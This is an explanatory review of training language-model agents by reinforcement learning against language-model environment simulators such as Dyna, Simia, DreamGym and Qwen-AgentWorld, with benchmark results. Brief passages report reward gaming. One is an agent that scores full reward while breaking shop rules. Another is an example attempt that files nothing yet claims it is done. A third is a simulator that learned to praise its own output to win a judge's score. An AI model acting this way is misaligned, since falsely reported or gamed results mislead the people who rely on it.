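# Training language-model agents in environments simulated by language models

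## Agents, environments and learning from a model of the world

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action (a call to a software tool, a click on a web page, a message to a person), reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The agent needs something to act on while it learns, normally running software such as a shop's order system, a website or a search engine.

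A second language model can take the software's place. It reads the agent's action and writes the response that the real tool or site might have returned, and the agent continues from there. The second model is the simulator, which papers also call a world model or an experience model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, dates the field's rapid expansion from 2025. The idea is much older. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a learning system build a model of its surroundings from experience and practise on that model between real actions. He called the scheme Dyna, and researchers often describe the new methods as "Dyna-style".

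### One task, three tool calls

Suppose that Mei Davis, a customer of an online shop, writes to the shop's agent that she wants to return a water bottle. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use a longer version of this task to test customer-service agents. In the short version the agent makes three tool calls:

1. It looks up the customer by name and postcode, and the tool returns her customer number.
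2. It fetches her order. The response lists a blue one-litre steel bottle at $54.04, in an order with the status "delivered".
3. It asks her to confirm, she agrees, and it calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her payment method. The order's status changes to "return requested".

It then writes to her that $54.04 will go back to her card.

Everything that responds to the agent is the environment: the tools, the order database behind them, and Mei Davis herself. The state is the environment's condition at one moment, here the contents of the database together with what the customer wants and has said so far. The agent never sees the whole state, only responses. The full sequence of its actions and the responses to them is the trajectory. The policy is the trained network's rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. Mathematically it is a probability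 distribution over possible actions, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. (The shop's written rules on returns, which papers in this area also call a policy, are just text that the agent reads.)

Papers use the word "state" in different ways. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean what the agent can see. This suits the paper's purpose, since a simulator that writes text has no underlying database.

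The reward is the score for the attempt, which in τ-bench is either 1 or 0. A program gives a 1 only if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce and the agent's messages contain the figures the customer asked for. This check is fast and leaves little room for dispute, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the shop's rules by filing the return without asking for confirmation and still score 1.

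### Learning from several attempts at one task

Much of the work on simulated training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Algorithms of this type need a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to judge whether a given reward is better or worse than expected. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead runs the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to single written answers, while *AgentMath* (2025) applies the same formula to whole trajectories that include tool use.

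If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Take four attempts at the water-bottle task, of which one succeeds.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files the correct return | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Returns the wrong item | 0 | −0.58 |
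| 3 | Misreads the rules and refuses | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Cancels nothing, files nothing, says it is done | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 1/4, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4}$, or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every action in attempt 1 in proportion to 1.73 and lowers the probability of every action in the others in proportion to 0.58. A clipping rule limits the credit the objective gives for moving any probability far from its old value in one update. The update applies to the agent's own actions, with the environment's responses used only as context for those actions.

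This method assigns credit crudely. Attempt 2 may have looked up the customer correctly, and the lookup still gets −0.58. But if all four attempts open with the same lookup, the one push up and the three pushes down roughly cancel, and most of the net change falls on the steps where the attempts differed.

It also follows that the agent learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update scales exactly with $\sigma$, which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ attempts, the group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. This is 32% for groups of four when the agent succeeds one time in four, and 66% for groups of eight when it succeeds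 one time in twenty. Hard tasks therefore need large groups, which can take many tool calls. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and 64 attempts at the water-bottle task would take nearly 200 tool calls for a single update on a single customer.

### Why developers want a simulator

Attempts in a group can be compared fairly only if they all start from the same state. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can return a delivered order only once. If an agent practised on a live shop, one successful return would change the order's status, and every later attempt in the group would fail whatever the agent did, unless someone reset the order. Developers can do this by reloading the database if they own it, but they can't reset someone else's website.

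Chen and colleagues, whose system DreamGym trains agents against a simulator, list the lack of resets among several problems with training in real environments. Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting an item on a real site. Most environments come with a small, fixed set of tasks, and checking that a new task is feasible can take an expert's time. Live pages change, which makes rewards noisy. Large batches of attempts may also need a separate container or virtual machine for each copy of the environment.

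Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, also raises problems of time and privacy. An agent that does machine-learning engineering may wait hours for the result of one action. By then the policy has changed, so the agent's trajectory is out of date and training on it makes the update unstable. A computer-use agent that practises on a live account could move someone's money. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, stress that each new domain needs its own tools, interfaces and reward function. *CM2* (2026) names the upkeep of real programming interfaces as the fundamental limitation, and calls simulation by language models the "dominant paradigm" for avoiding it.

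All of these papers propose or defend simulators, so their criticism of environments written in code may be biased. Code works well enough for a shop with a small database, which Yao and colleagues built from data files and a few Python functions. The case for a simulator is much stronger when no copy of the environment exists, or when a developer wants thousands of different environments and cannot write them all.

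### Dyna

Sutton described the scheme in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* in 1990 and in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* in 1991. For each state $x$ and action $a$, the Dyna-Q variant keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking $a$ in $x$. It then repeats four steps.

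1. **Act.** In state $x$, take an action $a$ in the world, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $y$.
2. **Learn directly.** Move $Q(x,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(y,b)$: the reward just received plus the value of the best action $b$ available next, discounted by a factor $\gamma$.
3. **Update the model.** Adjust the model so that, given $x$ and $a$, it returns $r$ and $y$.
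4. **Learn from the model.** Pick a state and an action, get $r$ and $y$ from the model instead of the world, and apply the update of step 2. Do this $k$ times, then go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same learning rule and differ only in where $r$ and $y$ come from, so one can replace the world with a model without redesigning anything else.

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton) tested the idea on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal, using a related variant that stores the policy separately from the value estimates. With $k = 0$, plain trial and error, the path from start to goal shortened over many trips. With $k = 100$, the system had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without the model, the first trip taught the system only the last move before the goal, and each further trip would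 add about one more. With the model, the system was already working backwards from the goal through remembered squares halfway through the second trip, and by the end of that trip its policy reached almost to the start.

Sutton also changed the maze after the systems had learned it, which made their models wrong. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the Dyna-Q systems found the detour after about 800 steps, while the related variant earned almost no further reward. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path intact, the only system to find it was a version of Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time. Nothing prompted the others to explore. An agent corrects model errors that block it, because it runs into them, but an error that hides a better option can last indefinitely.

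### Deep Dyna-Q

The maze system could store every state in a table, but a conversation has far too many states for that. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tables with neural networks and applied the scheme to an agent that books cinema tickets by talking to a customer. The agent chose among symbolic moves, such as asking for the date or telling the customer a start time, and was not a language model in the present sense. Other modules translated between those moves and English.

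In place of the maze model, Peng and colleagues used a small network that imitated the customer. It took the state of the dialogue and the agent's last move and predicted the customer's next move, the reward, and whether the conversation was over. They first trained it on 280 labelled conversations that they had collected through a crowd-work site. Then, as in Dyna, they ran a loop in which the agent held a real dialogue and learned from it, the customer model learned from the same dialogue, and the agent practised on $K$ simulated dialogues. The agent earned 80 points for a booking that met all the customer's wishes, lost 40 for a failure, and lost one more for every turn.

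In most of the experiments, an existing user simulator played the "real" customer, which made large runs practical. The agent without simulated practice needed about 180 dialogues to reach a 50% success rate, while the agent with ten simulated dialogues for each real one needed 50. After 300 dialogues, their success rates were 65% and 78%. A third agent, which got ten times as many real dialogues in place of the simulated ones, reached 84%, which is what the second agent would have reached with a perfect customer model.

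Peng and colleagues' results with a customer model they had stopped updating matter more for later work. The agent that practised on this frozen model was ahead after 100 dialogues (59% against 43%), but the lead was gone by 300 (64% against 65%). They also found that low-quality simulated dialogues did no harm at the start but were likely to hurt once the agent had become good, so they cut $K$ in the late stages by a rule of thumb.

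A repeat of the experiment used people as the customers. After 100 dialogues, the agent trained with ten simulated dialogues per real one succeeded 56% of the time, while the agent trained without them had not succeeded at all. After 150, the figures were 64% and 41%. Each figure comes from only two training runs, though simulated dialogues also helped in the larger experiment.

Work on the same lines continued, and *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) still combines direct learning, model learning and planning. The larger change came from using general language models as simulators. The customer model of 2018 was trained on examples of cinema bookings and could simulate only those. A large language model is trained on so much text about shops, airlines and file systems that it can often generate a plausible response from a tool's description alone. This makes it possible to skip steps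 1 to 3 of Dyna, and current systems differ considerably in how many of the steps they keep.

### What a language model can stand in for

The network in Deep Dyna-Q supplied the customer's moves and the reward. A language model can supply both, as well as the responses of tools and websites, in any combination the developer chooses.

In τ-bench, a language model (GPT-4) plays Mei Davis from a written description of who she is and what she wants. The tools are ordinary code, and a program computes the reward. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines a simulated customer with executable tools and fixed data. Simia, by Li, Inan and colleagues, uses a model for more of the roles. OpenAI's o4-mini writes each response based on the tool descriptions, the expected response formats, one example trajectory and the interaction so far. When the attempt ends, the same model reads the trajectory and assigns a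 reward of 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues' simulator also returns the reward, and it writes new tasks by varying old ones.

A language model can also help build a code-backed environment by writing a program, with a database or a set of web pages, that then responds to the agent without the model. The main distinction in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* is between systems in which the language model computes each transition and systems in which it writes the code that does.

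In one of Simia's examples, the agent requests the details of a customer named Nina Cho. The example trajectory in the simulator's prompt contains no such request, so the simulator makes up a plausible profile with an email address, a date of birth, a credit card and a membership level. A code-backed environment would read a stored record, and would return the same one if the agent asked again twenty steps later. In the simulated environment, her date of birth is recorded only in the text of the conversation, and the simulator has to copy it correctly every time it comes up. But a program can answer only the calls that its code covers. A person or a model has to write and debug that code for each new domain, while the simulator needs only a description of the tool.

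## How a language model is turned into an environment simulator

### Prompting an existing model

The cheapest simulator is an existing language model with a long prompt. Simia works this way: o4-mini keeps its original weights, and only the prompt ties it to a particular shop or office suite. Li and colleagues, who built Simia, publish the prompts. The one for airline and retail customer service sets out a procedure:

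1. If the agent's message contains a tool call, check its format. Return an error if the call lacks the required tags or contains malformed JSON, a standard text format for structured data.
2. If the call is well formed, look for a related result in the reference trajectory and reuse it.
3. If there is none, generate a reasonable result from the call's parameters.
4. If the agent is waiting for a person, write the customer's next message.
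5. If the task is complete, write a marker that ends the conversation.

Step 3 produced the invented profile of the customer Nina Cho. It includes a reservation number that fits the conversation and a date of birth that nothing in the conversation supports, and the agent can't distinguish between these two kinds of detail.

The prompt is stricter for OfficeBench, a benchmark of tasks across office applications such as calendars, email and spreadsheets. It lists the actions that each application allows, and any other action must fail. It also has a field for the task's "testbed data", although Li and colleagues present Simia as working without such data. If the field holds the files that the task is about, the simulator has to invent much less. Li and colleagues also use OfficeBench to compare simulated training with real-environment training, so the comparison may overstate how well simulators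 work when they have only a tool description.

A prompted simulator is limited by what the underlying model learned about the environment in training. The survey by Li and colleagues cites an evaluation in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely exceeded 65% when they had to get a whole procedure right. Developers can add knowledge without further training by retrieving tutorials and adding them to the prompt. Another method lets an agent explore the environment once, condenses what happened into written rules of cause and effect, and puts those rules into every later prompt.

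### Training on recorded responses

A developer who has recordings of the real environment can train the simulator on them. DreamGym's experience model learns from public trajectories, such as those on the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. For a shopping site, it writes a clean list of the elements on the page instead of reproducing the page's code, with its headers and tags. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from interaction that is varied, informative and causally sound even if it is not perfectly realistic. Leaving out the code also makes the simulator easier to train, since it has far less text to predict.

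At step $t$ the model receives the current state $s_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$, along with three further inputs. The history of the attempt helps it stay consistent, and the task instruction $\tau$ helps it judge success. The last input is a set of $k$ similar steps $d_1, \dots, d_k$ from a store of past experience. To find them, an encoder $\phi$ turns each pair of state and action into a vector, and the system picks the stored steps whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to $\phi(s_t, a_t)$. If the agent clicks "track order", the retrieved steps can show what appeared after similar clicks. The model then writes a reasoning trace $R_t$, and from it the next state and the reward:

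$$(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) = \mathcal{M}_{\exp}\left(R_t \mid \{(s_i,a_i)\}_{i=0}^{t},\ \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k},\ \tau\right).$$

The reward is 1 at the final step of a successful attempt and 0 everywhere else.

The recordings contain no reasoning, so Chen and colleagues have a language model write a trace $R_t^*$ for each recorded step, explaining why the action led to the state that followed. They then train the experience model to minimise

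$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(R_t^* \mid x_t) + \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid x_t, R_t^*)\right],$$

where $x_t$ stands for what the model reads at step $t$ (the state, the action, the history and the retrieved steps) and $\theta$ for its weights. The first term rewards a good explanation of what the action will do, and the second rewards the right next state given that explanation. The reward has no term of its own and enters only through the explanations. There is also a mismatch between training and use. The model that wrote the traces could see what had happened, while the simulator has to write its trace before there is any outcome to explain.

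The store of past steps starts with real recordings, and the system adds newly simulated trajectories as the agent trains. This keeps the examples close to what the current agent does, but a mistaken simulated response can later become an example for the simulator to follow.

The experience model also picks which tasks to vary when it writes new ones. It gives priority to tasks with high reward entropy, meaning the agent's attempts are split between success and failure. The agent learns most from these tasks under GRPO.

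Developers have trained a simulator with only 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools in 300 domains. At run time it needs the arguments of the call and a prompt describing the tool.

The number of trajectories, or recorded attempts at a task, that a simulator needs depends on how open the environment is. Word2World, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, trained simulators on GPT-4o's trajectories in five text environments. For closed worlds such as a household text game, more data stopped helping at about 20,000 trajectories, and the simulators predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy. Simulators were still improving at 70,000 trajectories for a simulated web shop and at 160,000 for a large collection of software tools. WebWorld, a simulator of the open web, used 1.06 million real trajectories.

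### Predicting the whole response or only the change

Suppose an agent clicks "add to basket" on a page that is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the basket counter changes from 0 to 1. A simulator that predicts the full state writes all 3,000 tokens again, nearly all of them copies, while one that predicts only the change writes "the basket now shows one item".

Predicting only the change takes less computation and focuses training on what the action did. But the agent still needs to see a full page, so the change has to be applied to the old one. DynaWeb, a system for training web agents, predicts a description of the change and then reconstructs the next page from it. Full-state prediction suits environments with short responses, such as text games and command lines, where the agent needs the complete response at every step. The survey also describes hybrids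 that first write out the change as reasoning and then produce the whole response.

Neither format is best for every use. In one comparison the survey reports, descriptions of changes worked about as well as full pages for scoring an agent's candidate actions a few steps ahead, but got worse faster than the other formats as the number of steps grew. A model trained to predict full pages can learn to copy the old page, because the copy is almost always nearly right. Qwen-AgentWorld, which trained a simulator on a far larger scale, deleted recorded steps in which the screen had not changed, usually because of a slow system or network, since they would have taught the model to repeat the previous screen whatever the agent did.

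### Qwen-AgentWorld's three stages

DreamGym and Word2World adapt a finished language model, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes predicting environments a training goal from continued pretraining onwards. The Qwen team's model has versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It covers seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, search engines, websites, Android phones, desktop computers, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. For the three graphical environments, it reads and writes text descriptions of the screen instead of images.

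The team used more than 10 million trajectories. Some came from its own servers, where agents did automatically generated tasks. Others came from public terminal recordings and logs, or from earlier in-house agent training. Each training prompt describes the environment and the available actions. It can also give an initial state, such as the installed packages and free disk space, and an instruction on how the simulation should go.

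During continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trajectories formatted as conversations, with the agent's actions on one side and the environment's responses on the other. The team adds specialist text on law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's information system takes medical knowledge. The model learns nothing from many recorded responses, such as those from a tool that returns whatever text the agent sent it. The team finds these by measuring how many words of the response already appear in the action. In the responses that copy the action most closely, it counts only 5% of the tokens towards the training loss and keeps the rest as context for later turns.

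Supervised tuning teaches the model to reason before it predicts. For each of 10,250 recorded situations, a general reasoning model wrote three attempts at the next response, and a judge picked the best. The team discarded the situation if even the best attempt was poor, which left 7,094 examples.

**Reinforcement learning.** The simulator now predicts a response and receives a reward for how well the prediction matches the real one. A language-model judge scores the prediction on five dimensions. On some of the data, a program also checks a fact that has a definite right answer. The team weights the two signals nine to one. The reinforcement learning set has 92,308 trajectories, and the simulator predicts only one turn from each. When the team used several turns from the same trajectory, the examples shared long openings and training soon collapsed.

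Two other rewards worked badly. In one, a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the untrained model was closer to the real response, and the simulator learned slowly. In the other, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This barely worked, because the judge's answers became nearly arbitrary once the predictions were good. The simulator also learned to praise its own output in responses such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The program's checks guard against this, as does a rule that gives no credit for praise where the judge requires an exact match.

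In a separate experiment, the team started from an in-house model with no simulator training and ran the last stage on terminal data alone. The score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and the scores on search, software projects and MCP tools rose by 11.8, 11.5 and 5.0 points. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains on the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems very quick for new knowledge, so part of the gain may come from learning what the task and the judge require.

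### Measuring fidelity

To score a simulator, a researcher needs real responses to compare with its predictions. Zuo and colleagues built a test set, AgentWorldBench, by running five strong agents on nine existing benchmarks in real environments and recording what came back. Each of its 2,170 examples gives the simulator a real interaction up to some turn, plus the agent's next action, and asks for the environment's response. A judge then compares the prediction with the recorded response on five dimensions:

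- **Format:** whether the response has the right structure, such as a valid JSON record or a correct shell prompt.
- **Factuality:** whether the file contents, search results and returned values are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether the response agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** whether it behaves like the real environment in style and in the values it gives.
- **Quality:** whether it leaves out anything important or pads the answer.

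Much of a simulator's output doesn't need to match the real environment's exactly. A simulator can't predict which process number a real machine would assign, so any number in the valid range will do. Similarly, any plausible contents will do for a file that existed before the session began and that the agent has never opened. But if the agent reads back a file it wrote earlier in the session, every character has to match what it wrote.

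The team chose the judge with a test modelled on Turing's. Each candidate saw two responses in random order, one from the real environment and one from a simulator, and had to pick the real one. The team reasoned that a judge that can do this must be using the details that separate a faithful response from a merely plausible one. They chose GPT-5.2, which did best of the three candidates. It also scored the simulators most harshly, but all three candidates ranked them in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

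The table shows some of the results from June 2026, scored from 0 to 100. The last column comes from a separate set of tests in which programs check whether the simulator follows instructions, reproduces errors and keeps track of earlier changes.

| Model | Judge's score, overall | Judge's score, search | Program-checked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.71 | 37.82 | 67.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 37.26 | 72.93 |
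| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 29.30 | 70.72 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.39 | 36.69 | 57.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 28.79 | 67.57 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, before simulator training | 54.74 | 30.81 | 60.04 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B, before simulator training | 47.73 | 25.98 | 48.21 |

The 58.71 is the best overall score in the comparison, but it is less than half a point above the score of GPT-5.4, a general model with no known training as a simulator. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded Qwen-AgentWorld on the same five dimensions that the benchmark scores, and the outside models had no such preparation. On the program-checked tests, Zuo and colleagues describe the larger model's 67.12 as second place, but their own table puts it fourth. The 35B model scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the judge but ten points lower on the program-checked tests. Simulator training clearly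 helped both Qwen models on both measures, though it probably raised their scores with the judge by more than it improved their fidelity.

Search is the hardest environment for every model, and the best search score in the comparison is 37.82. A simulator has no access to the live web, so it can write a convincing page of results that gets the facts wrong. The judge gives zero for factuality when a response contradicts the reference answer. Simulator training also seems to have done some harm on search, since the 397B model's score on the program-checked search tests fell from 63.50 to 58.95 after training.

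AgentWorldBench scores one step at a time, and each step starts from a real history. A simulator in use continues from its own earlier responses, including any mistakes, so these scores probably overstate how faithful a long simulated trajectory would be.

Likeness to the real text may also be the wrong target. The survey by Li and colleagues describes BehR, a method that starts from the observation that a predicted page can resemble the real one closely and still omit the one product the agent was looking for. A clumsier page that includes the product would be more useful. BehR therefore takes a fixed reference agent $\pi$ and the action $a$ that followed in the recording, and asks how much the prediction $\hat{s}$ changes the probability of that action compared with the true state $s$:

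$$r = -\left|\log \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\right|.$$

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the agent is as likely to take the recorded action after the simulated response as after the real one. According to the survey, training on this reward made simulators substantially more consistent over whole tasks without lowering their exact-match accuracy on single steps.

### Simulators that do not write from left to right

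Most language models write tokens from left to right and can't revise them. This is awkward for a database record, where earlier fields may depend on later ones. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, tried masked diffusion models instead. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a recorded response, and the model learns to restore them from the rest of the response and the history. To generate a response, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. In Deshpande's example, the arrival date in a delivery record is fixed in advance. The model fills in the depot first, then uses it to complete the service and fee fields, which come earlier in the record.

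Deshpande trained simulators of both types on 239,403 trajectories from nine environments and compared their responses with real ones. On MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of real ones, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model scored 0.982 on held-out data from the same environments. The best left-to-right model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 0.932. The diffusion model was built from Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.699 after the same fine-tuning, so model size does not explain the difference.

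The ability to look ahead may not explain diffusion's advantage either. Another diffusion model in the study could attend only to earlier text, as Qwen3-8B does, and it still beat Qwen3-8B in 11 of 12 comparisons. Speed is a large part of the case for diffusion, because left-to-right models could reach similar fidelity by reasoning before they answered, but this took roughly four to five times as long as answering directly.

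Deshpande trained three agents for three environments that neither simulator had been trained on. Agents that trained against the 8B diffusion model succeeded more often than those that trained against a left-to-right model with 27 billion parameters, by 5.3 percentage points on average and in all nine combinations of agent and environment. One likely reason is that the diffusion model's responses were more varied. With the left-to-right simulator, every attempt received the same reward in 47.3% of the groups of attempts, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 34.6% for the diffusion simulator. This evidence is correlational. Deshpande is the paper's only author and works at Patronus AI, an AI company, and the agents were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

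The diffusion simulator referred to things that did not exist in the environment less often than the left-to-right model (3.9% of turns against 8.7%), but it corrupted unique identifiers more often (2.9% against 0.6%) and was more likely to repeat itself when a tool returned results over several pages.

### A database that exists only as text

Both types of simulator have the same weakness because they have nowhere to store the state. In the water bottle example, Mei Davis might go on to ask about other products after the return, and the agent might check her order again late in the conversation. The right-hand column shows an invented but typical failure.

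| Turn | Agent's call | Response from a real database | Response from a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fetch the order | Bottle, $54.04, "delivered" | Bottle, $54.04, "delivered" |
| 3 | Return the bottle | "return requested" | "return requested" |
| 19 | Fetch the order again | Bottle, $54.04, "return requested" | Bottle, $54.04, "delivered" |
| 20 | Return the bottle again | Error: the order is not in "delivered" status | "return requested" |

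The simulator's response at turn 19 repeats the order record from turn 2 word for word. The format, item and price are right, and the only error is that the order is still marked "delivered" after the return at turn 3. The database changed one field at turn 3 and has held the new value ever since. The simulator has no such field, so at every turn it has to work out the order's status again from its context, which contains a complete record marked "delivered" and, further down, a short message that a return has gone through. Copying the record from turn 2 is an easy mistake because that record looks most like the answer the simulator needs. The agent now has reason to believe that its return failed, and when it files a second one, the simulator accepts it.

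Some facts are harder still because they appear nowhere in the text. Suppose Mei Davis has a gift card with $20.00 on it, a refund adds $54.04 and a later purchase takes off $30.00. A database stores the resulting balance of $44.04, but a simulator has to find all three amounts in the conversation and calculate the balance each time the agent asks for it.

Good simulators can stay consistent with earlier turns to a surprising degree. In one hand-picked example from Zuo and colleagues, Qwen-AgentWorld keeps user and page identifiers consistent over nine calls to a simulated workspace in Notion, a note-keeping service. In another, it predicts that a file is 53 bytes by counting the characters it had displayed several turns earlier. When the team tested simulators on turns that depend on an earlier change, the best model passed 88% of the tests with MCP tools, but no model passed more than 56.1%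 in terminal sessions.

Errors also become more common as an attempt gets longer. Deshpande checked simulated responses against the environment's expected state. The diffusion simulator passed 96.8% of the checks in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25, while the left-to-right simulator fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. These rates are high for a single turn, but failures accumulate over a whole task. If each response passed with probability 0.96, independently of the others, only 44% of 20-turn attempts would have no failures ($0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$). Real errors tend to cluster, since one contradiction leads to more, so the share of attempts without failures is probably higher than 44%, and the attempts that do fail probably contain more errors.

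### Environments written as code

Code-backed environments have a place to store the state. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, Agent World Model gives each environment a small SQL database and turns every tool call into a query, with conditions that must hold before and after it. In the shop, these conditions could require that an order be "delivered" before a return and "return requested" after it. This would prevent the mistake at turn 20, and a program can decide the reward by reading the final database. The system has produced more than 1,000 environments this way.

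The generated code can be wrong too, so much of the work in these systems goes into checking it. EnvScaler uses two agents, one that probes a new environment with unusual cases and one that inspects how the state changes. It produced 191 verified environments, and the trained agents kept improving as the number of environments grew. CLI-Gym starts from a working machine and runs destructive commands on it, which creates a repair task with a known healthy state. Developers can reproduce a bug in a program and fix it, while an error by a language-model simulator may not appear again on the next run.

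Code covers a narrower range of environments, however, because a developer has to be able to state the rules. This is possible for a shop, a game or a file system but not for the behaviour of the open web. Checks written for one kind of environment also do not transfer to others. A test of database conditions is no use for a software project, and Li and colleagues point out that the field has no general standard for a correct generated environment. Deshpande adds that when a system generates tasks, tools and rewards one after another, a fault in one component spreads to later ones, and that such environments are hard to adjust to bring out a particular behaviour in the agent.

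Zuo and colleagues instead give up determinism to cover search engines and live tool servers that nobody can practically rebuild in code. A developer could in principle combine the two approaches, using a database to store the facts and a language model to write everything else. Li and colleagues call this combination underexplored.

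## Reinforcement learning on simulated tools and websites

### One training step

Replacing software with a simulator leaves the learning algorithm as it was. What changes is where the training program sends the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has to book a one-hour meeting for Bob on Tuesday, an invented task in the style of OfficeBench. One update goes like this:

1. The program picks a batch of tasks and starts several attempts at each, for example 16 tasks with eight attempts each.
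2. The agent writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a call that creates a calendar event from 12:00 to 13:00.
3. The program puts the action into the simulator's prompt, together with the tool descriptions and the history of the attempt. The simulator writes the calendar's response.
4. The program adds the response to the agent's context, and the agent chooses its next action. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches the turn limit, which ranges from six to 50 turns in the experiments below.
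5. A judge, often the same model as the simulator, reads the trajectory and returns a reward.
6. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and adjusts the agent's weights. The simulator's weights stay the same.

The program then discards these attempts and starts new ones with the updated agent.

A real calendar returns the same response to the same call in every attempt if the attempts start from the same data. A simulator usually samples its responses, so two attempts that make the same call can get different ones. If the simulator invents a conflicting meeting in only one attempt, the rewards may differ by luck, but GRPO treats the gap as a difference in skill. Putting the contents of Bob's calendar in the simulator's prompt reduces the problem, and larger groups average out some of the remaining noise.

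### Office tasks

Li and colleagues, who built Simia, ran this loop on OfficeBench for 64 updates. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and o4-mini was both simulator and judge. The agent trained on tasks that need one application and was tested on tasks that need two or three.

The agent had already learned from invented examples in an earlier stage called Simia-SFT, in which a language model wrote each trajectory in one go: the user's request, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' responses. Li and colleagues started from o4-mini's trajectories on 76 one-app tasks and generated 30,000 new examples, most of them meant to involve several applications. A program repaired broken JSON and removed examples that called nonexistent tools, but nothing checked whether the invented responses were correct. The model being trained then learned to imitate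 the agent's side of these examples.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks that Qwen2.5-7B solved at each stage, with o4-mini for comparison.

| Training | Two-app tasks | Three-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Imitation of the 76 original trajectories | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Imitation of 30,000 simulated trajectories | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
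| The same, then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |
| o4-mini, for comparison | 86.3 | 70.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Simulated reinforcement learning added another 6.9 and 7.2 points on the two tests, while real-environment training added 3.0 and 1.3. Most of the published percentages fit test sets of 51 two-app and 55 three-app tasks, so the simulator's lead would be about two tasks on one test and three on the other, which chance alone could easily produce. The result suggests that simulated training was no worse than real-environment training here, which is useful to a developer who can't run the real environment.

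Gains from reinforcement learning were smaller on τ²-Bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench. Averaged over its airline and retail tasks, Qwen2.5-7B went from 40.1 after imitation to 42.8, and the newer Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.0. Li and colleagues didn't compare this with real-environment training, since τ²-Bench needs a simulated customer in any case. Most of the improvement again came from imitation, which raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2. However, the seed examples came from the same airline and retail domains as the test, so these results are weak evidence about tools that the simulator has to invent from scratch.

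### Better error messages or hints from a stronger model

Li and colleagues were surprised that the agent benefited more from the simulator than from the real environment. They attribute this to the simulator's more informative error messages. In their example, when the agent's calendar entry fails, OfficeBench returns a short, fixed failure message, while the simulated calendar adds that the event overlaps with a lunch break. After the simulator's message, the agent adjusts its plan and eventually earns the reward.

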